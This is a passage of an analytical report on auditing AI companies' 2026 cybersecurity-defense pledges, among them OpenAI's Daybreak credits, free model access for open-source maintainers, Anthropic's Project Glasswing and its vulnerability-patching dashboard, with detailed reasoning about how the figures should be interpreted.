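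If the three credit pledges are separate, they total up to $150 million, against $4 million in cash. When it launched a further program on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This is a frank admission from the company with the most reason to claim success. It does not prove that Anthropic chose the wrong mix of cash and credits, since credits can pay for writing and testing patches as well as finding flaws. But if the main shortage is now of people to check and install patches, more cash might help more than more credits.

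### A billion dollars in six months

OpenAI made the largest of these pledges on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized use of Daybreak, the company's program that gives verified defenders access to AI models for security work. The offer gives priority to organizations with few resources, such as water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced the pledge at a summit of 300 security leaders.

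Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI is less clear about what it will count towards that total. Near the top of its announcement, it says the $1 billion covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, but further down it commits $1 billion in access alone. The word "subsidized" also means that recipients may have to pay part of the price. If a water company pays half price for usage listed at $100,000, OpenAI could count either the full $100,000 or only the $50,000 discount.

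OpenAI said it was "targeting it to be consumed over the next six months", which gives a due date of 3 March 2027. OpenAI would not strictly break its word by missing this target, but it is a better test than Anthropic's "up to $100M" because it has a date and refers to credits defenders use rather than credits OpenAI makes available.

The target is demanding because defenders would have to use an average of about $5.5 million in credits a day for the 181 days between the two dates. Two days of that usage would exceed the $10 million that OpenAI promised in February. OpenAI says that 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces already use Daybreak. If they alone used the $1 billion, each would need to use about $500,000 in credits, or $2,800 a day. Many of them probably don't qualify, since they include cybersecurity companies and law enforcement agencies, so much of the usage would have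 to come from organizations that are new to Daybreak and have small staffs.

OpenAI had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. It says teams used this support to review code, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running. It did not say how much of the $1 million they used. To reach the new target, OpenAI would need the equivalent of a thousand such offers, all fully used.

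Applicants must also be approved first, and OpenAI warns on its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that applying guarantees neither funding nor a particular timeline. Some vetting is sensible for models that could help attackers, but it takes up part of the six months. If almost nobody started until November, the daily figure for the remaining four months would rise to about $8.3 million.

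OpenAI did not promise to publish an interim figure, and its announcement gives none for credits awarded or used. The announcement mentions a meeting of utility companies from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together serve more than half of the US population, but as Help Net Security notes, these figures describe attendance. OpenAI is also running a pilot with an information-sharing center for state and local governments. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has not said how many organizations are in the first group.

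At a steady pace, defenders would have used about $500 million by 3 December, halfway through the period. Use would probably start slowly, so a lower figure would not mean that the program was failing. A low total in March would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had refused anyone credits either, because a utility with one overworked security employee may have no time to use them. To show whether a low total came from few awards or little use, OpenAI would have to publish the value of the credits it awarded and the value that recipients used, minus whatever they paid themselves.

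## Checking free access for open-source maintainers

Credits mostly go to organizations, but Anthropic and OpenAI offer individual maintainers free subscriptions to the AI assistants they sell to the public. On 27 February 2026, Anthropic began offering six months of Claude Max 20x, which cost $200 a month (Willison, 2026, *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*). By 7 March, OpenAI was offering six months of ChatGPT Pro, which cost the same (Willison, 2026, *Codex for Open Source*). At list price, each subscription was worth $1,200. Anthropic offered up to 10,000, so its offer was worth at most $12 million.

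The table's Anthropic column shows the company's offer as of November, based on its *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* and its sign-up page, *Thank you for everything you ship*. The OpenAI column is based on an August copy of OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*.

| | Claude for Open Source | Codex for Open Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 February 2026 | By 7 March 2026 |
| Who qualifies | People who pass one of several tests of how widely others use their projects or how much they contribute; others can make a case | Core maintainers and people who run widely used public projects; others can make a case |
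| What they get | Claude Ultra (at first, Claude Max 20x) | ChatGPT Pro; for some, API credits and Codex Security |
| How long | Six months from activation | Six months of ChatGPT Pro |
| Places | 10,000, which Anthropic may increase | No figure |
| Closing date | None (at first, 30 June 2026) | None |
| Afterwards | Access ends unless Anthropic extends it; people may re-apply | Not stated |

### How Anthropic's offer changed

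At launch, an applicant needed a project with 5,000 stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main source of JavaScript packages. *Anthropic offers free Claude Max access to open source developers* (Gülen, 2026) reported that applications would close on 30 June. Anthropic widened the criteria in early July, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic пообещала подарить подписку Claude Max на полгода авторам открытых проектов*. Applicants could now qualify if 500 other code repositories depended on their projects, or if other projects had accepted 100 of their contributions in the past year. The new criteria suit a defensive purpose better, because the number of dependent projects is a better indication of how far a flaw could spread than stars, which measure popularity.

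By August, the offer no longer had a closing date. FOSS Force's *Anthropic’s Claude for OSS Program Adds Codenotary’s immudb* (2026) described it that month as open until Anthropic chose to close it. It was still open in November, with the same cap of 10,000. Under its terms, Anthropic stops reviewing applications once it reaches the cap, so after nine months it had presumably approved fewer than 10,000 people.

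By November, the plan recipients got had also changed from Claude Max 20x to Claude Ultra, and a checker would need both plans' usage limits to know whether that was an improvement. A plan can also change during someone's free period. In July, vc.ru reported that subscribers' plans would include Anthropic's Fable 5 model only until the 12th, after which they would have to pay extra for it.

In *Now Available* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and other server software, announced on 11 November that its maintainers would get Claude Ultra free. Anthropic's criteria already covered these maintainers in July. Unless Anthropic says it has added places for them, the announcement belongs in the existing entry.

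### When the six months ran out

The earliest free periods would have ended on 27 August for Anthropic and in early September for OpenAI. Under Anthropic's terms, people who already had a paid plan go back to it at their old rate unless they cancel, and everyone else returns to the free plan.

Recipients can now also apply for another six months. This seems to be new, since Gülen reported in March that each person could apply for only one subscription. Under the original closing date, applications would have closed two months before the first free periods ended. It is unclear whether Anthropic had made the change by late August, when the first recipients would have needed it. Approval for a second period is not guaranteed, because Anthropic reviews each new application under the criteria that apply at the time.

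OpenAI does not explain on its page what happens after six months. In an April copy, the *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* let the company vary how long a benefit lasts and change or end the program at any time.

Maintainers' accounts would help here, but the few public ones cover earlier stages. In *Codex for Open Source*, O'Toole thanks OpenAI for six months of ChatGPT Pro, which he planned to use for coding, review and routine maintenance on his database project, rqlite. In June the developer of a free invoice generator wrote in *Codex for open source*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, that he had applied twice and heard nothing. He may have been rejected, since both companies write only to people they accept.

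A participant in *Codex for Open Source*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported losing access altogether. OpenAI rejected the appeal without giving a reason, and its support staff sent the participant back to the same appeal form, which produced an automatic refusal. The participant denied ever sharing the account. This is only the participant's version, but OpenAI's terms allow it to revoke a benefit for any reason, so recipients can't count on the full six months.

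No maintainer appears to have publicly described what happened when their free period ended, and neither company appears to have announced a general extension. The lack of an extension would not break a promise, because both companies offered only six months.

### Working out when to check

Under Anthropic's terms, the six months begin when the recipient activates the subscription, which can be up to 90 days after the activation link arrives. For a maintainer who receives a link on 11 November 2026 and uses it that day, the free period ends on 11 May 2027. If she waits until the last day, 9 February, it ends on 9 August.

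A checker who asked her in March whether she still had free access would learn that Anthropic was delivering the subscription, but nothing about renewal. If she had activated it at once, the time to ask about renewal would be just after 11 May. If she also had a paid plan on hold, the checker could ask after 11 April whether she had been notified, because Anthropic says it "will" email such people at least 30 days before billing resumes. It only "intends" to send everyone else a reminder.

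The checker would have to wait until after 9 August to count how many of the people who received a link on 11 November kept their access. Anthropic accepts people continuously, so the checker would need separate dates for each month's recipients. Under OpenAI's terms, the activation period is whatever the company tells each recipient, so a checker would have to ask recipients for their dates.

### From places offered to flaws fixed

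Six numbers would show what a free-access program achieved: places offered, applications received, places granted, active users, users who stayed after the free period, and the amount of security work done with the access.

The number of places offered is the most the developer has promised to provide. The number of applications shows demand, but a popular program can still reject nearly everyone. The number of places granted shows how many people the developer accepted, but some will let the activation link expire or try the assistant once and stop. Active users are the people who keep using it, and the developer should define "active", for example as use in at least three of the past four weeks.

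A count of users who remain after the free period should separate any who received another free period from any who now pay. When a volunteer starts paying $200 a month, the developer gains a customer but is no longer giving that person anything.

Security work includes the flaws that maintainers confirm and the patches they write with the assistant's help. It is the hardest of the six to measure because maintainers also use an assistant for new features and paperwork. Anthropic's terms don't require any security work and describe the subscription as recognition and support for people who build and maintain open-source software, so Anthropic's program is only loosely a defensive pledge.

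Anthropic has published the number of places it offers, but apparently none of the other five figures. OpenAI gave one figure in April, when it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted security workers. It said Codex for Open Source had reached over 1,000 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

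This figure comes closest to the number of places granted, but it counts projects rather than people. Since a project can have several maintainers and a maintainer can have several projects, the number of people could be higher or lower. The figure also doesn't show what the projects received. Help Net Security describes the program as free security scanning, whereas OpenAI's page offers scanning only to some applicants. A project could apparently count as "reached" because one maintainer had a ChatGPT subscription.

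The figure doesn't measure security work, and it could not have covered retention because the program was less than two months old and nobody's six months had ended. OpenAI also said that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws, but did not say how many were in these 1,000 projects. Projects may also get help through Patch the Planet, another OpenAI program, so a fix in one of the 1,000 might not result from the free access.

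### Which models maintainers received

Claude Ultra and ChatGPT Pro are general assistants that can write and review code and find some flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic also have separate models that they restrict because of the models' cyber abilities. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers, and a free ChatGPT Pro subscription did not include it. Anthropic's program page and terms do not offer Mythos.

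The difference may matter less to maintainers than to other defenders. GPT-5.4-Cyber can analyze compiled software without its source code, but maintainers already have their own projects' source code. The model also refuses fewer legitimate security requests, which would be more useful to a maintainer testing whether a reported flaw is exploitable.

Codex Security falls in between. It monitors a project's code, checks possible flaws and proposes fixes. OpenAI grants access case by case because of the capabilities of GPT-5.4, the model available at the time. It has not said how many maintainers have received access.

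In April Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation wrote that Project Glasswing was designed to give maintainers "access to these tools for free", meaning Mythos Preview and similar models. A free Claude subscription does not fulfill that promise. Some maintainers may have used Mythos Preview through an organization in Glasswing, but they should be counted under Glasswing.

Since October, maintainers have also been able to benefit from Mythos without using it themselves. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* explains that Anthropic's OSS Scanner uses the company's strongest models, including Mythos, to search open-source projects for flaws, then sends reports to the maintainers. Maintainers of accepted projects get the model's findings but can't use it for other tasks.

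### Whether access is what maintainers lack

Zemlin argued that only organizations with large budgets had been able to afford the best security tools, and that maintainers would adopt them widely only if they were free. A free subscription saves money for a volunteer who would otherwise have bought one, and it may also save time. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarizes a Linux Foundation survey in which people working alone or in small teams often reported immediate gains from AI.

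The same survey also supports the critics, who say that projects are short of people to review what AI produces. Among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Respondents estimated that 31% of the changes submitted to large projects were low-quality AI output, compared with 25% across all projects. These figures concern code contributions rather than security reports, but the same people often have to read both. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures.

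Anthropic has said that human checking is a bottleneck. The OSS Scanner avoids it by sending reports that nobody has reviewed, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) notes that the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. It therefore suits overworked volunteers least.

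The reports seem good. Professional security testers examined 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical, and Anthropic said only one was invalid. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. At that rate, maintainers would waste little time on false alarms, but they would still have to fix the real flaws.

A free assistant could still be useful despite the shortage of reviewers, since O'Toole planned to use his partly for review. The best evidence would be how long projects took to deal with security reports before and after their maintainers got access, compared with similar projects that got none. Neither company appears to have published such data.

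Critics also see the offers as a way to recruit customers. FOSS Force calls Anthropic's program both a giveaway and a marketing tool, "something like an audition", in which developers learn how to fit Claude into their work before the free period ends. Its example is Codenotary, which planned to use Claude on immudb, an open-source database important to its business. When the free period ends, a company like that may be able to pay, but a volunteer who has come to rely on Claude may have to stop using it.

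The six-month limit could be meant to turn maintainers into paying customers, but a company that wants to help and can't predict the cost might also set one. On its page, OpenAI tells maintainers to use whichever coding tools they prefer, including other developers' tools, although the subscription and credits are for its own services. The share of recipients who later paid would show how well the offers recruit customers. It would not establish the motive, because maintainers might also pay after an offer meant only to help, if the assistant had saved them a lot of work.

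## Checking partnerships with defenders and the reports they promised

A maintainer who receives a free subscription can say so. A partnership is harder to check because it gives a whole organization access to a model, often one that the public can't use, and the organization may have agreed to keep the details private. A checker needs to find out who got access, to which model, for how long and on what terms, and what the partners say came of it.

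Some offers leave little to check because they don't say how many organizations will get access. In April 2025 Google offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model for security work, free to selected organizations for research. Later that month Meta announced the Llama Defenders Program, which offered partner organizations a range of security tools, some of them not open to the public. Confirmation from one recipient would show that the company had begun to deliver, but no count of recipients could show that it had fallen short.

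Anthropic and OpenAI made similar offers in 2026 but named some partners and published figures, so outsiders can check more of what happened.

### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic said that the roughly 150 organizations it added to Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026 were based in more than 15 countries, and that some worked in industries that the first group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

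Each of the 150 organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Capital Brief reported that the expanded program included about 200 organizations, but this was the number Anthropic had announced, and fewer had access on 2 June. A checker would need to know how many of the 150 met the requirements, and when, to count actual users.

Anthropic declined to name the new organizations or their countries, according to IDM. The Financial Times got some names from other sources. According to Capital Brief, the newspaper reported that NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the companies Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom had access. A checker can ask each of them to confirm this, which isn't possible when only the total number is known.

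For the first few weeks, confidentiality agreements also limited what members could tell outsiders. According to Tech Brew, the partners had asked for these agreements, but in May Anthropic changed them to let members share findings and methods with other companies' security teams and with the public. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing Anthropic at the time, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent risks. A partner's silence in April is therefore weak evidence that it found nothing. Silence in the autumn is slightly stronger evidence, though partners still have no duty to speak.

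### The 90-day report

Anthropic's public report on Glasswing was due by 6 July. On 22 May, day 45, the company published what it called an initial update. It does not appear to have published a separate report by the deadline, so whether it met the deadline depends on whether the update counts as the report.

The update covers the lessons, fixed flaws and improvements that Anthropic had promised to describe, though it gives little detail on some of them. The main lesson was that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress, rather than finding them. Anthropic cited 271 fixed flaws in the Firefox browser and 75 serious ones in open-source projects. As improvements, it said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster.

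But a company that calls something an initial update seems to be promising another. Anthropic also wrote that it would provide "much more detail" once users had widely installed the patches. Some readers were still waiting in June. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by a critic of the project, advised delaying any decision based on Anthropic's claims about Mythos until the promised report arrived on 6 July.

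The April wording favors Anthropic because it allows an early report with little detail. The lack of detail also had a good reason. Under the usual disclosure rules, a flaw reported to a maintainer on launch day could stay secret until 6 July, the day the report was due, so a report at day 45 was bound to leave out most of the flaws.

A fair record would mark the promise as kept on 22 May, with limited detail, and add a new entry for the promise of further detail. Anthropic set no date for this second promise, and "widely deployed" has no agreed meaning, so it will be much harder to break. Anthropic gave fuller figures on 6 October, day 182. A checker who counted only those figures as the promised report would have to mark it three months late.

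In the May update, Anthropic also advises software developers to release fixes faster and make updates easy to install. It advises people who run networks to install patches sooner, require more than a password to log in and keep thorough logs. Anthropic concedes that none of this is new. It gave the advice in its own name, so these are not the recommendations it had promised to write with security organizations.

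The same goes for a policy change in November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Disclosure was one of the seven subjects on the April list, but the new deadline applies to Anthropic's own reports.

Anthropic and its partners shared some of what they learned, as promised in April. By May, Anthropic was offering qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview, including software that maps a body of code, scans it and sorts the findings. Cisco, a launch partner, had published the specification for its own evaluation system so that other defenders could build something similar.

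### What the partners found

In May, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it was not quite clear who had found them. Anthropic credits the total to itself and its partners at the top of the update, but to the partners alone further down and again in June. The difference could be large, because Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects had found an estimated 6,202 flaws in the same severity range.

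The results for named organizations are more useful. Anthropic says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. The figure counts fixes, and Firefox updates automatically for most users, so many of the fixes probably reached people's computers quickly. Outsiders can compare the figure with the security advisories Mozilla publishes with each release. The advisories probably won't list 271 separate entries, because Mozilla often groups memory errors found by its own staff under a single CVE number. Mozilla's own total, with an explanation of what it counted, would be better evidence than the advisories or Anthropic's figure.

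Anthropic adds that this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, which would put the earlier number at 27 or fewer. Part of the increase may have causes other than the newer model, since Mozilla may have spent more time or money on the second search or got better at running one. It is also unclear whether the 271 fixes should count as part of Glasswing, because Mozilla was not a launch partner and Anthropic lists its result in a passage that covers both partners and outside testers.

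Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, is harder to check. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not give that rate or say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed. Most of these systems presumably run on Cloudflare's own machines, so the company can fix them without issuing an advisory or asking anyone to install anything. This makes repairs easier but leaves no public record of them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 2,000 bugs have been fixed unless Cloudflare discloses it.

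A partner's account is less independent than an auditor's would be. Partners received free use of a model that their competitors might not have, and they may want to keep that access. But a partner knows what it repaired, and its customers may hold it accountable for what it says.

The closest the update comes to an outcome is Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. An intruder had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic did not name the bank, so outsiders cannot confirm the story.

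By October the partners' total had grown to at least 129,000 flaws of all severities. Only 33 organizations had supplied data for it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That averages about 3,900 flaws per organization.

If all 200 or so organizations had joined and each had found as many, the total would be about 780,000, six times the reported number. Anthropic may have reached its estimate of "at least five times" some other way, but assuming that the partners who sent no data found almost as many as those who did gives roughly the same figure. The partners who sent no data may well have found fewer, because organizations that found a lot have more reason to answer a survey, and those that joined in June had at most two months to look.

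The figures for repairs have even larger gaps. Punto Informatico reports that organizations had released more than 9,300 patches, which suggests that they had fixed about 7% of the 129,000 flaws. But Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many issues they had patched. If those partners had found half of the flaws, the rate among them would be about 14%. One patch can also fix several flaws. These rates are too unreliable to use for scoring a promise. Anthropic could improve on them by publishing the number of flaws found and the number fixed for the same set of organizations.

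Poireault (2026) reported a much lower number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, citing a researcher's finding that Glasswing had led to only 217 fixes after seven months. The number comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted fixes in Anthropic's public record of its own open-source findings. That record would not include any fixes Cloudflare or Microsoft made in private code, so 217 can't be used as the partnership's total.

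### Whether Glasswing survived its successor

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. A replaced program, like a replaced model, counts as persisting only if the same beneficiaries keep access at least as good as before. For a partnership, the developer must also still be committed to publishing the same reports. The table applies this test to the merger, using Anthropic's announcements and its help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as it stood on 2 December.

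| | Project Glasswing | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | About 50 organizations, and about 150 more announced in June | Existing members move to the Specialized Access tier |
| Models | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| People per organization | No limit in the launch announcement | Up to 25 |
| Reports to the public | One within 90 days, with more detail to follow | No new date apparent |

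Existing members seem to have kept their places in the program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that they did not need new approval for the models they already used. They might still need it for later models, although Anthropic says that each tier includes new models as they come out. The program included Mythos 5.2 by December, so members could now say whether they needed a review to get it.

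Access looks better in most respects. The models are newer, and Anthropic's safeguards block the least in the Specialized Access tier. The choice of tier matters. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of multistage cyber operations, with 50 attempts under the settings of each tier it tested. Under Defense Access, the broadest tier, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the next tier up, the safeguards interrupted none and 34 succeeded. If Anthropic had moved Glasswing members into Defense Access, they would have lost much of their ability to test their systems by attacking them, which was part of the work Anthropic had expected of them in April.

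The limit of 25 people could reduce access for a company the size of Microsoft. Such a company can apply for Defense Access for the rest of its security staff, with no default limit on numbers, and for Red Team Access for up to 75 people. Anyone can also use Anthropic's ordinary models to look for flaws in source code they own. But if an organization had given Mythos to hundreds of engineers under Glasswing, most of them might now have a more restricted version. Anthropic's help page doesn't say whether former Glasswing members are exempt from the limit, so finding out would mean asking the members.

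Specialized Access is also an odd fit for some Glasswing members. Anthropic now describes the tier as meant for organizations that test critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems, by attacking them, and says that most organizations doing defensive work on such systems do not need it. It reviews new applicants together with the US government. Many Glasswing members got access to scan their own code, and some might not qualify if they applied today. Their access depends on Anthropic's decision to carry them over, so a checker should ask them again after a year.

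Glasswing has continued as a way of giving access, but Anthropic appears to have dropped the reporting part. The new program has many rules about what members must let Anthropic see, including records of their use so that it can watch for abuse, but no apparent schedule for telling the public what members achieve. The 90-day report was a one-time commitment, so leaving it out of the new program breaks no promise. Anthropic still owes the further detail it promised in May, despite the merger, but that promise has no date.

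### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI made fewer measurable commitments when it started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Teams that needed stronger or more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program, but OpenAI set no target for the number of participants and no date for reporting results.

In April OpenAI named 17 companies and organizations that had "signed up to support these efforts", among them Bank of America, Cisco and Oracle. That phrase doesn't show which of them could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, the restricted model at the time. OpenAI did say that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, received the model to test its abilities and safeguards. This testing is useful, but it doesn't fix anyone's software, so the two bodies shouldn't be counted as defenders.

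By June OpenAI had replaced the model with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it again released only to trusted defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says that in the previous month the company had set up Trusted Access partnerships with six countries, including Japan and Germany, and with EU institutions such as ENISA. Daybreak now covered Trusted Access along with OpenAI's other security work, and in September OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces in it. One organization can have several workspaces, so this figure can't be compared with April's 17 to measure growth.

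Trusted Access is easier to trace than Glasswing because OpenAI kept the name and basic arrangement and changed the models. It is less clear whether the original participants stayed. Six of the 17 participants from April are among the 28 companies whose logos OpenAI displayed in June for a new partner program. Most of the other eleven are banks and investment companies, which would have no reason to join a program for security vendors, so their absence doesn't suggest that they left Trusted Access.

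There is no account of what the participants did with their access. OpenAI said in June that its models had helped defenders find and confirm flaws in Firefox, Safari and several operating systems, but it did not say how many flaws, which defenders found them or how many they fixed. Its published scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber measure the model's performance on tests. In April OpenAI said it wanted participants to share what they discovered, but that statement did not commit OpenAI to report anything itself.

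The two companies' partner lists also overlap. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were Glasswing launch partners and appeared on OpenAI's April list. Cloudflare, which Anthropic cites as a Glasswing partner, was on OpenAI's list too. When Palo Alto Networks released five times its usual number of patches, Anthropic presented this as a sign of progress since Glasswing began, but OpenAI's models or Palo Alto Networks' own engineers may have found some of those flaws. Unless partners say which tool found each flaw, Anthropic and OpenAI could both claim the same fix, and adding their totals would count it twice.

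### Access through a partner's product

Unlike the partnerships described so far, OpenAI's June partner program lets security companies such as Fortinet, Okta and Sophos, and consultancies such as KPMG, build OpenAI's model into the products and services they sell. Their customers benefit from the model without using it directly. The program provides GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, not the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber, though the two are easy to confuse because OpenAI announced both in the same post.

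Anthropic announced a similar plan for Mythos 5 on 21 August. It argued that the greatest risk comes from people who can instruct the model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert is far less able to use it in an attack. This arrangement could reach hospitals and small utilities that would never qualify for access to a restricted model or have the staff to use one.

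On the day of the August announcement, Mythos 5 became available to Enterprise customers in Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, but it was still "coming soon" in partners' tools. A checker could easily misread the announcement and record the model as delivered in both. By December, Anthropic was accepting applications from companies that wanted to offer customers this kind of defensive product, and it aimed to decide on each application in about a week. Products that let customers give the model their own instructions were not yet eligible.

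The number of partners is a poor measure of follow-through, because the beneficiaries are the partners' customers. One security company might switch the model on for thousands of customers while another tries it out with three. A product's release notes could show when the model went live and which version it was. A checker would also need the security company's figures for how many customers had used the feature and how many suggested patches they had accepted.

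## Counting fixes when the developer publishes a record

Partners that repair their own private code mostly leave no public trace. The flaws Anthropic finds in open-source software are easier to track. On 22 May 2026 the company published a dashboard that counts them at each stage, from a model's first report of a possible flaw to a released patch. It also published a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can compare Anthropic's totals with the individual entries, and the two don't always match.

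### From candidate to patch

The dashboard first counts candidates, which are all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude finds, before anyone has checked them. One of six outside security firms working with Anthropic then tries to reproduce each problem. If the firm succeeds, the finding counts as confirmed, even if somebody else has already reported the bug or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. The firm also rates the flaw's severity and writes a report for the maintainers.

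Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without having a firm check them first, and warns that these may include false alarms. It counts a finding as acknowledged once the maintainer responds, and as patched upstream once the project releases a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. The fix has to come after the report but need not result from it.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
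|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by an outside firm | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firm | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after a firm's check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without one | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

The May column comes from a copy of Anthropic's original page, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives most of the same figures.

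The firms had checked 8% of the candidates by May and 17% by November, so most were still in the first row. The firms had also confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after a firm's check. Others had already reported some of these bugs, but Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

Anthropic also counts identifiers, but its May and November figures are not comparable. The May figure of 88 covered advisories for patched flaws, while the November figure of 733 includes every CVE and GHSA number issued for a finding, patched or not. One advisory can also cover several findings. For example, an advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three, and one of those findings has two CVE numbers.

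### Two patch rates

Maintainers had patched 6.1% of the reported findings by May and 12.4% by November. The patched findings were 0.4% of all candidates in May and 1.7% in November.

The share of reports is the better measure of how Anthropic's reporting is going, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The share of candidates is closer to what matters in a race with attackers, who could use a similar model to find the same flaws whether or not Anthropic has reported them. But it understates progress, because it includes 31,590 candidates that no firm has checked, and an unknown number of those aren't real. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but Anthropic gives them the ones that look most serious first, so a smaller share of the rest may be real.

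The improvement since May is also hard to measure because Anthropic changed what it counts. In May the candidates came only from Mythos Preview, but by November they included findings from other Claude models.

The treatment of duplicates matters more. In the November update, Anthropic stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn, which lowered three of its totals, including the number of reports. According to Poireault, the ledger now marks 1,654 entries as duplicates. If they all still counted as reports, November's patch rate would be 9.3% instead of 12.4%. Removing them makes sense because a maintainer fixes a bug only once, but the total for May might still include duplicates.

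These duplicates probably took up maintainers' time. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. A month later, it counted 3,225 reports sent without a firm's check. The difference is about equal to the number of duplicates, so roughly a third of the nearly 5,000 reports seem to have described a bug that Anthropic had also reported separately.

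Anthropic changed its description of these direct reports too. In May it said it skipped the firms' check when maintainers asked for unchecked findings. By November it said that it sent some findings directly and "also" did so on request. Carlini and colleagues had promised in April to announce in advance any relaxation of the rule that a person reviews every finding. The new wording might describe such a relaxation, or Anthropic's own staff might be checking these reports in place of the firms. A checker should ask Anthropic which it is before recording a broken promise.

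### Why new reports lower the patch rate

Suppose a project receives 100 reports in spring and fixes 50 of them by autumn. Its patch rate is 50%. If Anthropic sends another 100 the next day, the rate drops to 25%, although nobody has slowed down. Anthropic's total grew by almost 3,500 reports between May and November, more than twice the number it had sent before. Maintainers had received many of these too recently to have much chance of fixing them.

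A fairer measure would follow one group of reports over time. Anthropic doesn't publish one, but its totals limit what it could show. By 2 November, maintainers had held the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May for at least 164 days, well beyond the usual 90. They had patched 629 findings in total, including any reported after 22 May, so at most 39% of the earlier group had a known patch and at least 967 findings had none.

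The real share is almost certainly below 39%, because maintainers will have patched some of the later reports too. It should be at least 6%, the share they had already patched in May.

Duplicates, which make up about 23% of the November ledger, could raise the upper limit. If the May reports had the same share, they described only about 1,240 separate bugs, and the limit would be 51%. That figure is probably too high, since Poireault reports that the duplicates were among entries added after September.

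The 967 also aren't necessarily vulnerabilities that maintainers have neglected. Of the reports sent by 22 May, 71% went out without a firm checking them, so some were presumably false alarms, and maintainers may have decided that others weren't worth fixing. Still, the number of reported findings without a known patch nearly tripled between the two dates, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic's report total grew by about 21 a day, and its patch total by about three.

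Anthropic could publish, for each month, how many reports it sent and how many of those had a patch after 90 and 180 days, without naming any projects.

### What a hash proves

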